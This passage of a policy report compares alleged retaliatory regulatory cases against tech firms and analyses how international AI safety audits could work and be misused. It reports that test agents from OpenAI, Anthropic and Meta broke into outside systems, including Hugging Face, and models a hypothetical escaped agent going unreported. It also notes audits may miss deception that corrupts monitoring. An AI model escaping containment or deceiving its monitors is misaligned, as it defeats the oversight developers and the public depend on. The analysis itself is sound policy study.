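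This shows that the lawmakers behind the DMA had particular companies in mind, nearly all of them American, but not that they chose them for being American. The companies on Schwab's list controlled the app stores, search engines and social networks that European businesses depended on, and no European company had a comparable position. The claim about Chinese competitors doesn't fit the DMA well, because ByteDance is a gatekeeper and lost a court challenge to that status in 2024.

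The Commission replied to USTR's December post that its rules apply equally and fairly to every company operating in the EU. Two of the fines lend this some support, since American judges have ruled against similar conduct. In April 2025 a federal court in Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the advertising technology market, and five months later the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its conduct in that market. Also in April 2025, a week after the Commission fined Apple, a judge in California found the company in contempt for obstructing app developers who wanted to send customers to cheaper offers outside the App Store. The fines against Meta and X have no such American counterpart.

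The Commission also acts against European companies. In June 2025 it fined the German food-delivery group Delivery Hero and its Spanish subsidiary Glovo €329 million for cartel offences, more than it fined Meta or X that year. Like ByteDance, Zalando went to court to avoid stricter rules, in its case those of the DSA, and lost in September 2025.

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X partly over its advertising archive. The same day, it accepted TikTok's promises to repair its own archive and closed that part of the TikTok case without a fine. TikTok had offered to change and X had resisted, which is a legitimate reason for treating them differently. But an American official who saw only the results would notice that the Chinese-owned company got a settlement. The Irish privacy regulator had, however, fined TikTok heavily that May.

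American companies can also win in European courts, which annulled the Commission's €997 million fine on Qualcomm in 2022 and its €1.49 billion fine on Google over search advertising in 2024. A company that believes a fine is discriminatory can therefore challenge it there.

The charge of discrimination is weaker still for the AI inquiries. The first requests went to developers in several regions, and the two companies that received more attention had themselves reported serious incidents. Huxiu notes that Meta's Muse Spark had also got into outside systems during tests, yet the reports of possible formal cases name only OpenAI and Anthropic. If the Commission had been looking for American targets, it could have pursued Meta too. Within Europe, the Commission was criticized for doing too little. A European association of small technology firms said of the Hugging Face break-in that "Europe's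 response to it has been silence" (Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

Washington is investigating the same two companies. Bot Mutiny reports that the US Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on safety incidents on 14 October, the day that Virkkunen spoke publicly in Dublin about the European requests. A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the break-in violated California's computer crime law, which OpenAI denies. American officials would therefore find it awkward to call a European case over these incidents harassment. They could still object if the Commission imposed a fine for conduct during testing in the United States, because whether European law applied to that testing would depend on the disputed exemption.

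## What the seven cases share and where they differ

The table compares seven cases on the six signs of a retaliatory review, starting with the case where the evidence of retaliation is strongest. It leaves out Washington's threat against Mistral and other European firms, because that was open retaliation and involved no review.

| Case | Timing | Published reasons | Fit of remedy to harm | Comparable companies | Ending | Appeal |
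|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Micron, cybersecurity review | Amid new US and Japanese chip controls | No findings | Poor: no product named | Korean rivals spared | Ban in force | None for the supplier |
| 2. Qualcomm, merger control (NXP, Autotalks) | NXP stalled as tariffs began; Autotalks probe a day after rare-earth controls | Brief | No remedy imposed | Eight other authorities cleared NXP | Xi open to approving NXP during a truce; US says China agreed to drop chip probes | No decision to appeal |
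| 3. Nvidia, merger conditions | Opened a week after US controls; finding during trade talks | One sentence | No penalty yet | US and France also investigated Nvidia | Apparently still open, despite the same deal | No final decision to appeal |
| 4. Meta and Manus, investment review | Inquiry days after the sale; order weeks before a summit | None | Fits a wish to keep technology | First reversal of its kind | Companies obeyed | None |
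| 5. US federal ban on DeepSeek | No Chinese measure prompted it | Detailed | Good for the app, excessive for downloaded models | Moonshot and Alibaba spared so far | In force | Federal appeals court |
| 6. EU fines on US technology companies | Cases predate the tariff dispute; one fine reportedly delayed | Detailed | Fines far below the maximum | European firms fined under other laws | Fines stand; Washington wants them reversed | Courts have annulled earlier fines |
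| 7. DeepSeek, data-protection actions | Days after the app became popular | Detailed in Italy and South Korea | Mostly good | Italy also blocked ChatGPT | Settled in South Korea; Italian order stands | Courts; one annulled OpenAI's fine |

The columns on reasons and appeals are weaker evidence of retaliation than they seem. All four Chinese cases do badly on both and the three others do well, so these columns reflect differences between legal systems more than officials' motives. An agency that seldom explains its decisions will look retaliatory even when it acts in good faith. Timing, the treatment of comparable companies and how the case ended vary among the Chinese cases, so they are better evidence of why officials acted in a particular case.

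### Ranking the evidence

Micron comes first because it is the only case with good evidence of a political origin. The CAC spared Micron's Korean rivals, and Chinese officials privately linked the case to retaliation. The best defence of the review is that American suppliers had become unreliable, but even on that account it was a reaction to American policy.

Qualcomm would rank first if the cases were judged only by how they end. During a truce, President Xi was open to approving Qualcomm's purchase of NXP, which is the best single piece of evidence in any of the seven cases. But it concerns only how the case might be settled. Qualcomm needed Chinese approval for that purchase long before the tariffs, and it did fail to report its purchase of Autotalks, so politics may have entered both cases only after they had begun. SAMR's short investigations of Google and DuPont, which aren't in the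 table, would rank about where Qualcomm does.

The evidence that politics influenced the timing of the Nvidia case is strong. China banned exports of gallium and some other critical minerals to the United States in December 2024, in open retaliation for American chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). SAMR opened the Nvidia case the same month, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But SAMR did have conditions from 2020 to enforce, so Nvidia may have breached them even if politics determined the timing.

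Manus falls in the middle of the seven cases because the evidence of retaliation is mixed. The review office gave no reasons and allowed no appeal, but it gave up its leverage by insisting that the companies carry out the order.

In the American and European cases, politics has mostly worked in the foreign company's favour. Washington held off on blacklisting DeepSeek, and Brussels reportedly delayed fining Google. A government that delays enforcement to please another government is still politicising its law, but the delay is not retaliation. The privacy cases come last because Italy had treated an American company in much the same way and South Korea let DeepSeek return once it changed its conduct.

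These rankings could change. A published technical finding about Micron's drives would move that case several rows down. If the European Commission dropped its cases in return for lower steel tariffs, the EU fines would move towards the top, though the deal would be evidence that the Commission settled the cases for political reasons, not that it opened them for political reasons.

### What makes a review useful as leverage

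A review gives a government the most bargaining power when officials can open it at will, do not have to explain it, face little risk of a court overturning it and can end it in exchange for concessions.

Chinese merger control gives SAMR unusually wide discretion. Wolters Kluwer's *The 2025 Comeback of Chinese Merger Control Enforcement* examined seven recent decisions in which SAMR blocked a deal or attached conditions. Four of the deals were below the size at which companies must report them. Since 2022, SAMR has paused the review in about 80% of the cases that ended in conditions or a ban. Around half of those pauses lasted more than six months, and more than a third lasted at least eleven.

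Since the Nvidia decision, SAMR has also withheld whole conditions in at least four approvals issued in 2025. Outsiders can't judge whether a company has broken a condition they haven't read, so SAMR can raise a possible breach whenever it chooses.

Emch's *2025*, a Shanghai competition lawyer's account of that year's decisions, describes the first court challenge to a merger ruling by SAMR's central office. Beijing Tobishi, a Chinese drug company, wanted SAMR to block its takeover by a rival instead of approving it with conditions. SAMR upheld its decision, and a Beijing court dismissed the company's suit in December 2024. The judges examined the conditions in detail, which counts in the system's favour. But judges would face more pressure to side with the state in a foreign chipmaker's case during a trade war than in a dispute between two Chinese drug companies.

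The legal scholar Angela Zhang convincingly explains why such suits are rare. In Marquis's interview *Angela Zhang on why the West should pay more attention*, she says that the agency acts as investigator, prosecutor and judge and belongs to a large ministry that companies will have to deal with again, so they sue only when a fine becomes unbearable. Her outline of her book for the blog Chilling Competition (2021) also links the scarcity of appeals to the agencies' immense discretion.

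Zhang adds that China proposed several broad countermeasures during the trade war but seldom used them because it feared a backlash. Intervening in a merger let it target one company in a strategic industry. A broad tariff also hurts Chinese importers, whereas a stalled merger mainly hurts the buyer.

The Nvidia and Manus cases differ on the last feature, whether officials can lift the penalty. In November 2026 Beijing extended its suspension of the minerals ban, and Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that it "retains a re-escalation switch" if Washington's next chip measure goes further. Beijing can use an unfinished investigation in the same way.

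An agency's discretion, its duty to publish reasons and its exposure to court review matter more than which country it belongs to. Of the American measures, the Entity List was the one officials most clearly managed for diplomatic ends. Its administrators have wide discretion, publish only short reasons and face very limited court review, and they can add or remove a company as negotiations require. European fines are much harder to bargain with. The Commission has to publish a reasoned decision that competitors and consumer groups can hold it to, so dropping a case in exchange for a tariff cut would be public.

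### How much a coincidence of dates proves

Suppose Washington announces six trade measures against China in a year, spaced so that the seven-day windows after them do not overlap. The windows cover 6 × 7 = 42 of the year's 365 days. If SAMR opens a probe for reasons unrelated to trade, and is equally likely to do so on any day, the probe has a 42/365 chance, or about 11.5%, of falling in a window. The chance that three such probes, opened independently, all fall in windows is about 0.115³, or 0.15%.

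The figure holds only if someone picked the three probes before looking at their dates. If SAMR instead opened 30 unrelated probes over several years, about three or four would fall in the windows by chance, and the probability of at least three is about 69%. Commentators who wrote about those three without mentioning the other 27 would be treating a likely result of chance as a pattern.

The length of the window matters as much. Few critics decide in advance how close two events must be to count as connected. If the window after each of the six measures is 30 days instead of seven, the windows cover 180 days, and three unrelated probes all fall inside them 12% of the time. More frequent disputes also raise the chance. With 24 measures a year, separate seven-day windows would cover 46% of the calendar, and all three probes would fall inside them about 10% of the time. In 2025, tariffs, truces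 and export controls followed each other within weeks, so the year was closer to this second case than to one with six measures.

Governments also time their measures around each other, avoiding some moves before a summit and hurrying others, so neither side's dates are random. In one stretch of November 2026, Washington unveiled new chip controls, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Trump lobbied Nvidia to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. China then extended its minerals suspension, and a Chinese airline company agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. The Straits Times found no evidence that the Chinese gestures were connected with Huang's return, but a reader could easily have assumed that almost any two of these events were connected. Officials also have difficulty telling whether the other side's actions are connected. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told the newspaper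 that Beijing recognises that different American agencies have "different practices".

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the probes are independent. The Economist reports that Beijing is said to plan its trade responses at high-level meetings of ministries and regulators. If one meeting launches three probes, their dates count as one coincidence, with a probability of 11.5%. Such planning would also make the probes political, so the report supports the critics' conclusion but undermines their calculation.

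Even for a single probe, 11.5% is the chance that an unrelated investigation would begin within a week of a trade measure, not the chance that an investigation that began then is unrelated. If ten of 100 probes were retaliatory and all ten began within a week of a measure, about ten of the 90 ordinary probes would also do so by chance. About half of the probes that began within a week of a measure would then be ordinary.

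Timing is still some evidence that SAMR's investigations were retaliatory, mostly because of when they ended. The Google and DuPont investigations both started and stopped in step with the trade dispute, so anyone who doubts that they were retaliation has to explain two coincidences for each. For the 2025 Qualcomm investigation, the fact that three Chinese authorities acted within two days is much stronger evidence than the announcement's closeness to an American measure.

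### What larger samples show

Counting every decision an authority makes avoids the bias of looking only at striking cases. The best study of this kind covers the European Commission, which American officials accused of favouring European firms after it blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, a deal the US Justice Department had approved.

Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick (2018), in *Is EU Merger Control Used for Protectionism?*, tested whether the European Commission was biased against foreign buyers, using all of the more than 5,000 mergers reported to it between 1990 and 2014. Earlier studies, some of which found hostility to foreign buyers, had used between 96 and 245 cases. The Commission challenged foreign purchases of European companies about as often as comparable deals with other buyers, or slightly less often, and dozens of versions of the test showed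 no sign of bias.

Bradford and colleagues say that this shifts the burden of proof to the accusers, which seems right for mergers. It does less to defend the Commission's recent fines on American companies, because the data stop in 2014, before the Digital Markets Act and the tariff dispute. The method also can't be extended to fines for misconduct, because companies must report mergers, but nobody has a list of the misconduct that the Commission might have investigated and didn't. The three researchers concede this limit in an article for ProMarket, a site on competition policy. They argue that a protectionist authority would show its bias in mergers first, since the same department handles both kinds of case. That is fair for ordinary antitrust, but weaker for the Digital Markets Act, whose drafters had a handful of companies in mind.

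Foreign buyers may overlap less with their European targets than domestic buyers do. An unbiased authority would then challenge them less often, so equal challenge rates would hide some bias. The researchers' controls reduce this problem but may not remove it. A retaliating state also acts during particular disputes, so an average over 25 years would dilute the effect. *Can EU merger control resist the turn towards protectionism?* (Bradford, 2023) revisits the finding and considers whether it will last.

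China's numbers look worse, partly because they cover different periods. According to Wolters Kluwer, around 80% of the deals China has prohibited or conditionally approved since 2008 were foreign-only. Foreign-only deals make up a far smaller share of all SAMR reviews. Mondaq reports 179 approvals of foreign-only deals in 2020, when SAMR concluded 473 reviews, or 38%. Conventus Law counts 89 in the first half of 2024, about 30% of the total. Combining the 80% with the 2020 share gives an intervention rate for foreign-only deals more than six times the rate for others. The true ratio is lower, because foreign deals made up a larger share of reviews in the early years that the 80% includes.

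A high ratio is not necessarily evidence of bias. Two multinationals that must report a merger in China are often market leaders, and about 90% of the Chinese interventions involved a market in which the companies together held more than 35%. Emch considers that share similar to the level at which other authorities intervene, except in sensitive fields such as food and minerals. The legal scholar Svetlicinii argues that Chinese authorities use merger review more assertively on foreign companies because they can steer state-owned ones by other means. This is unequal treatment, but it would exist without any trade dispute.

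Wang, Huang and colleagues found in *A Reflection on China's Merger Reviews* that the Chinese authorities attached conditions to six of 72 semiconductor deals (8.3%) between 2016 and 2020, compared with 1% of all deals. The researchers, most of whom work for the consultancy Compass Lexecon, attribute the pattern partly to concentrated markets and to the risk that merged companies will tie products together. The chip deals that received conditions took 230 days on average, less than the 293 days for other industries, which would be surprising if officials were dragging them out. The researchers also found that SAMR had fined 50 unreported deals by October 2021, mostly involving Chinese internet companies, so Qualcomm is not the only company to have been penalized for failing to report a deal.

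These counts miss the cases that matter most. They include only reviews that ended in a decision, so they leave out Qualcomm's attempted purchase of NXP and Intel's attempted purchase of Tower. The omission could be large. MLex's *China's SAMR concluded 339 merger reviews in first half of 2025* (2025) reports that SAMR approved 329 deals without conditions and two with them, while companies withdrew eight. Some companies withdraw because they plan to refile or have changed their plans, but the official figures don't distinguish these withdrawals from deals abandoned because of delay.

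Sokol (2013), in *Merger Control under China's Anti-Monopoly Law*, tried to fill this gap by surveying lawyers. In 2012 he contacted 98 leading law firms outside China, and 87 told him about deals that clients had reported to the Chinese authorities and deals they had abandoned for fear of review. By the time his article appeared, the authorities had received reports of more than 600 mergers but published only 16 decisions. Sokol warns that political factors may play a large part in Chinese merger control, and notes that the law tells officials to consider the development of the national economy. A survey can find deals that are missing from official records, but lawyers' explanations for an authority's delays are their own views, and this survey predates the trade dispute by six years.

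Zhang's evidence is qualitative. She describes how the competition authority must consult the ministries responsible for industrial policy and get their agreement before it decides on a merger, so a decision is unlikely to have a single motive. The commerce ministry might want to respond to tariffs while another ministry wants cheaper components, and the decision will suit both. She also says officials are constrained by bureaucratic rules and the need to protect their own standing. Her account explains how retaliation could enter a case without anyone ordering it, but not how often this happens.

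Approvals don't prove that politics is absent, because officials can use an approval as a concession just as they can use a delay as pressure. Skadden's *Merger Control in a Changing Global Context* (2025) cites SAMR's approval of the merger of Synopsys and Ansys, two American software companies, as proof that complex deals could still get through. Slaughter and May's *SAMR Issues Three Conditional Clearances after Year-long Hiatus* interpreted that approval and two others in the same four weeks as a positive signal. But SAMR approved the Synopsys deal less than two weeks after Washington had lifted a short-lived restriction on selling chip-design software to China, so the approval may have been a concession.

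### What retaliation costs the state that uses it

A government loses very little by opening an investigation. The larger losses come later, and some affect people who had no part in the decision.

The obvious danger is losing foreign investment. Even in the United States, uncertainty about merger policy seems to have discouraged foreign buyers more than domestic ones between 2002 and 2017, and a foreign company has less chance of getting a bad decision corrected in China than in the United States. China's leaders seem to take the danger seriously. Emch reports that after the pandemic they told officials to be pragmatic with business, and SAMR blocked or imposed conditions on only four deals in 2023 and one in 2024.

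The loss is hard to see in merger filings. The 89 foreign-only deals in the first half of 2024 almost exactly match the 2020 pace, although China had raised its reporting thresholds that January. But large companies that already sell in China must file, so the figures reflect existing business more than new investment, and they omit companies that decide never to enter the market.

When a regulator brings political cases, companies come to distrust its ordinary ones too. In July 2025 SAMR ordered two Chinese drug companies to undo a deal they had completed six years earlier, which Emch calls a "chilling signal to dealmakers". No foreign government was involved. Yet a foreign company that has watched SAMR drop cases during trade talks can't easily tell an ordinary order like this from a political one, and may lobby its own government when it should be correcting its conduct. Dropping a valid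 case also hurts consumers and other businesses. If Google did abuse its position in China, Chinese phone makers lost their remedy when SAMR stopped investigating.

In *How China's Antitrust Tactics Undermine U.S. Tech Leadership*, Scanlon urged Washington to respond to retaliation by organising joint pressure through the G7 and the OECD. She also wanted more staff for the Justice Department's antitrust division, which had one person dedicated to China in 2023. Zhang was more hopeful in a podcast interview with ITIF (2021), pointing out that foreign governments can hold Chinese companies hostage just as China can hold theirs. This mutual vulnerability may restrain both sides, but there has been limited evidence of that since 2021.

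Suppliers and customers can also leave. China's controls on critical minerals helped force Washington to negotiate in 2025, and the White House announced minerals agreements with Japan, Malaysia and Thailand on the same trip that produced the truce with Xi. Finding other sources will take years because China produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, but buyers have more reason to try each time China uses the controls. Reviews similarly give companies that sell to China more reason to leave. Two years after the ban, Micron decided to stop supplying server chips to Chinese data centres.

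A government that wants domestic industry to take over partly wants foreign suppliers to leave. Whether a departure harms the country depends on how soon local companies can replace the supplier. Chinese companies have gained ground in ordinary memory but still trail in high-bandwidth memory, so driving away a foreign supplier of the latter would hurt Chinese AI developers first.

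## How international AI safety audits would work and where they could be misused

An AI safety audit is an independent check of an AI developer's safety claims, systems and practices, based on more than public information. If governments required AI developers to pass an audit before entering a market, they would gain the kind of power over foreign developers that SAMR has over foreign mergers. Governments have not agreed on an international audit system, but several proposals are detailed enough to show where officials would have to use their own judgment, and so where political motives could influence their decisions.

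### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Each member's own regulator would license large models, the companies that train them and the data centres they run in. The organisation would check whether each country had adopted the agreed standards and could enforce them. A country without enough qualified staff could ask the organisation to inspect its companies.

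If a country failed its audit, members would refuse imports of goods made using its AI anywhere in the supply chain, and they could stop selling it advanced chips. In one version, members must impose these trade bans to be certified themselves. Governments often leave treaty breaches unpunished because each hopes that another will bear the cost. Under this version, a government that wanted to avoid punishing a breach would have to change its own laws and risk losing its certificate.

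Aviation already works roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well countries supervise their airlines, and countries use its standards when they decide whose planes to admit. China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if the issuing country's requirements meet the agency's minimum.

The main advantage is that foreign inspectors would usually not see the leading developers' code, because the developers' own national regulators would inspect them. Foreign inspectors would see it only if a country asked the organisation to inspect on its behalf or, in an optional version, had to accept foreign inspection of its companies as a condition of trade. The drawback is that a careful developer would lose its foreign customers if its country's regulator fell short, and could do little about it, much as Mistral could do little about European fines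 on Google. Trager and colleagues also expect a certificate to be necessary but not sufficient for buying advanced chips, so Washington could accept China's regulators and still refuse to sell chips to China.

### Four levels of company audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors examine companies directly. They would audit the whole company, because a developer can have a well-protected public chatbot and a much riskier internal system. They would rate the confidence their conclusions deserve on a four-level scale.

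| Level | Duration | Typical access | Rough cost | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key systems, samples of training logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
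| 3 | Several years | Full access to all models, decisions and relevant staff | Several million dollars a year | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level could be achieved immediately. They expected the second by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and thought the others might be ready during 2027. They linked the fourth level to verifying cooperation between the United States and China, where each side would have to assume that the other might cheat.

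At the first level, auditors take most of what a company tells them at face value. A foreign government could reasonably refuse to rely on such an audit, and a government that wanted to keep out a competitor could give the same reason. This complicates any early agreement between the two countries.

Brundage and colleagues hope that customers, insurers and investors will demand audits, and they want governments to require them when buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. Their proposal would not require any government to accept an audit's result. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think auditors should count the refusal against it.

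### Inspectors who watch the tests

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how the United States and China could check each other's tests of AI models. In the simplest arrangement, international inspectors would watch the developer's researchers evaluate a model. This is better than trusting a written report, but the inspectors must be able to confirm that the right model is being tested without learning enough to copy it.

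A secure area on the chip could compute a short fingerprint from the model's weights and code and sign it with a secret key. Inspectors would compare this with the fingerprint of the model in public use. If the two matched, inspectors would know the models were the same without having seen either. Scher and Thiergart doubted that 2024 chips could keep this area secure against a well-funded state.

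*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proposes sending inspectors into developers' offices to review code, interview staff and check that promised safeguards exist. It also suggests inspecting data centres at short notice on suspicion of cheating, as chemical-weapons inspectors can do at chemical plants. It leaves the consequences of a violation to later work. Under the treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), an international network of government AI safety institutes could order a developer to pause if it judged the risks unacceptable.

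### An American certificate for foreign open models

MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, makes the proposal closest to an ordinary market rule. A neutral standards body would set limits on the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test all models, including American ones, against these limits. Cloud companies, the code-sharing site GitHub and the AI-hosting site Hugging Face would have to make sure a foreign open model had an American certificate before hosting it.

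An uncertified model would lose its main American distribution channels, although people could still download it from a foreign site. The plan relies on platforms to enforce it, much as the Berlin privacy commissioner relied on Apple and Google when she reported DeepSeek to them. The platforms' job would be easier under this plan, because they would only have to check for a certificate rather than interpret foreign surveillance law.

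### Five ways to misuse an audit

People who design verification systems know that the systems could be misused. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists misappropriation "toward harmful ends" among the risks of its own work. No international AI audit has taken place yet, so evidence of misuse has to come from other reviews.

Officials could keep a foreign model out by delaying its certificate. China never formally rejected Qualcomm's purchase of NXP or Intel's purchase of Tower, but the buyers abandoned both deals while waiting for approval. A delay would hurt an AI developer at least as much because models age quickly. Brundage and colleagues count a system as "frontier" only while it is no more than a year behind the best. In recent merger reviews that ended in conditions or a ban, more than a third of the pauses by SAMR, China's antitrust regulator, lasted at least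 eleven months. A pause that long would take up almost all the time a new model counts as frontier.

The people who write audit standards could set them to favor domestic companies. When EU lawmakers set the thresholds for the Digital Markets Act, they knew the size of the companies they would cover. The writers of AI standards could choose thresholds with similar knowledge. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds for training compute ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

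Some standards would favour one country even if officials wrote them in good faith. A rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would be sensible for safety, but no developer of an open-weight model could meet it, and Chinese companies typically publish their weights. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international body could sometimes adopt a standard on one country's recommendation without a technical explanation, to protect that country's secrets. Other members would have to trust that the standard was really about safety.

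The worry about trade secrets has a precedent in nuclear inspection. Trager and colleagues report that countries are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to learn about nuclear technology. AI audits might be more tempting to misuse this way, because a training method is easier to take than a centrifuge. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires its agency to protect commercial secrets. But it also lets the United States and China run their own verification, and it bars the treaty's technical body from filtering the information it gives them for this purpose. None of the seven cases shows officials passing a foreign company's secrets to a domestic rival, so there is less recent evidence for this kind of misuse than for the others.

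Secrecy rules could also put a developer in Nvidia's position. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may restrict which foreign nationals can see certain technical information. An American developer might therefore have to refuse a request from Chinese auditors to obey American law. If the auditors did not accept that reason, they would count the refusal against the company.

One agency could also collect information for safety purposes and another could use it to punish the company. In the Manus case, China's commerce ministry began with questions about export rules, and the planning agency then reversed the sale under investment rules. The Irish privacy regulator built much of its case against TikTok on the company's own assessment of Chinese law. That was ordinary enforcement, but it shows that a company's compliance documents can help an authority that wants to fine it.

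Brundage and colleagues propose that regulators receive the full audit report in some cases and that other government bodies receive a lightly redacted one. Auditors at the second level would see samples of training data. If these included personal data that the developer had collected without a legal basis, the audit could lead to a privacy fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Some observers might even treat the fine as a sign of good governance. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries on cross-border AI cooperation and enforcement partly by whether they have issued rulings or administrative decisions about foreign AI providers since 2024, and a retaliatory fine would meet that criterion just as a justified one would.

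Finally, a government could reopen an old approval. In 2025, SAMR accused Nvidia of breaking conditions it had accepted in 2020. An AI certificate would be easier to reopen under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, because it would lapse whenever the model or its safeguards changed significantly. This rule makes sense because an audit of last month's chatbot may reveal little about one that can now use new tools. But they acknowledge that experts do not agree on how large a change should trigger a new review. If a company updated its product every few weeks, each update would give a hostile regulator a new opportunity to reopen the approval.

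### One audit from request to verdict

Suppose the United States adopted MacCarthy's certificate and required a second-level audit for it. A Chinese developer publishes an open model and applies for a certificate so that American platforms can host it. The durations below are invented, except for the slow figure for accepting the file, which matches the 116 days SAMR took to accept Nvidia's Mellanox filing. Every step involves a discretionary decision.

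| Step | Discretionary decision | Fast (weeks) | Slow (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer files its request | Is the file complete? | 1 | 17 |
| Certifying body sets the scope | Which versions and risks must auditors examine? | 1 | 4 |
| Body approves an auditor | Does a conflict of interest or security concern rule this one out? | 1 | 6 |
| Auditor asks for logs, documents and interviews | Does the developer have a good reason for refusing any of them? | 2 | 10 |
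| Auditor tests the model | How many attempts, and how hard to push? | 8 | 14 |
| Developer disputes the draft findings | Retest, go to arbitration or move on? | 2 | 8 |
| Body gives its verdict | How should it treat a borderline result? | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | 16 | 63 |

The fast audit takes under four months and the slow one more than fourteen. An official could defend each slow step on its own, but by the end the model would probably no longer be worth hosting. Checking that the auditor tested the right model leaves almost no room for discretion, because anyone can compute the fingerprint of an openly published file.

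An auditor could misuse the test itself by running it several times and counting only the highest score. Suppose a biological-weapons test has 200 questions, and a model fails if it answers 60% or more correctly, since a high score suggests dangerous knowledge. A Chinese model that would average 58% over many runs is just inside the limit. Chance typically moves its score by about 3.5 percentage points in either direction, so it has roughly a 31% chance of reaching 60% in one run. If the auditor runs the test five times with new questions each time, the chance that at least one score reaches 60% is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%.

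Auditors can legitimately count a model's highest score from repeated tests, because its first result may understate what it can do. Scher and Thiergart warn that evaluators can fail to draw out a model's full abilities. Auditors could abuse this method by testing a foreign model five times and an equally capable American one only once. Both reports would be accurate, and a reader who saw only one of them would find nothing wrong.

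Now suppose the Chinese model's best score is 62%. The certifying body still has to decide what that score means. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that can't do well on a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well isn't necessarily dangerous. A model might answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. They also quote the UK's AI Security Institute, which wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

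The verdict therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. If officials must show that the model is dangerous, 62% is not enough to refuse a certificate. If the developer must show that it is safe, as some of the treaty proposals Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would require, the body can refuse the certificate and give an honest reason. It could also grant one on condition that the developer submit every later version for testing, which would let officials repeat the procedure whenever they wished.

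### The disclosure problem

Safety audits depend on companies being candid about what has gone wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic told EU officials about the break-ins by their models in 2026 and, as Stanciuc reports, now face possible proceedings over them.

Suppose a company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion has a test agent that escapes but does no visible damage. The highest fine under the AI Act would be 3% of turnover, or €600 million. If the company thinks reporting the escape carries a 10% chance of that fine, the expected cost of reporting is €60 million. If it thinks an unreported incident has a 5% chance of coming out, and that a full fine would then be certain, the expected cost of silence is €30 million. The same cap applies whether or not the company reports, so silence is cheaper on these figures. A real company would also consider its reputation and its staff's reaction, which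 may change the answer.

Incidents without a victim are the most at risk of going unreported. OpenAI could hardly have hidden the break-in at Hugging Face, because Hugging Face ran its own investigation. If an agent got out but was caught before it reached anyone else's systems, its developer could easily keep the incident quiet, although other developers could learn as much from it. Employees would likewise have a reason to write less down if auditors could read internal messages about safety, as they could at the third level, and foreign regulators might receive the findings.

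Companies can't expect their reports to protect them from all consequences, because a developer could then escape punishment for serious negligence by reporting it. The AI Act also requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents, so disclosure is only partly voluntary. Italy's privacy regulator fined OpenAI partly for failing to report a data breach, although a court later annulled the fine because the regulator lacked jurisdiction.

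The problem arises even when the regulator acts in good faith, and there is no good evidence that the European inquiry is in bad faith. Political suspicion would make the problem worse, because a company that expects a foreign government to use its report in a trade dispute will estimate the chance of a fine at much more than 10%.

### The case for shared audits

Shared audits could help American and Chinese users keep access to each other's models, which MacCarthy argues they will lose unless each government gets some assurance about safety. Chinese authorities have approved no American model for use in China, and by July 2026 they had told Chinese users to uninstall Anthropic's models, saying that security flaws would allow American surveillance. The US government has since ordered civilian agencies to stop using DeepSeek. A US ban on Chinese models would also disrupt American companies,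 because Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

MacCarthy admits that some American officials may want a ban because it would protect domestic companies, as tariffs on Chinese electric cars protect American carmakers. An audit would not remove that motive, but it would give a foreign developer a way to respond. DeepSeek returned to South Korean app stores after changing its practices, but it is not clear that any change would satisfy the US order against it.

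Audits could also have helped in some of the cases where suspicion was greatest. If an auditor had tested Micron's drives and both governments had accepted the report, the CAC would have had to point to a flaw or explain why it was ignoring a clean result. The same is true of the alleged backdoor in Nvidia's H20.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) adds that certification would give AI systems easier access to foreign markets and spare companies from repeating the same compliance work in each country. It proposes extending to AI the international accreditation networks through which countries already recognise each other's certificates. It also says certification would give regulators "political cover", which could help officials admit a foreign model against domestic pressure. Officials could also use a failed audit as cover for keeping a foreign model out.

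Shared audits could also make further agreements possible. Wasil and colleagues argue that governments are much more likely to accept rules when they can check that others are keeping them. Scher and Thiergart think that shared, anonymous channels for reporting incidents would build trust without exposing the most sensitive information. Experience in finance is somewhat encouraging. According to Trager and colleagues, 76% of countries complied with the international recommendations against money laundering in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, after a system of country audits and blacklists put pressure on them. These figures measure compliance, though, and it is much harder to tell whether criminals launder less money.

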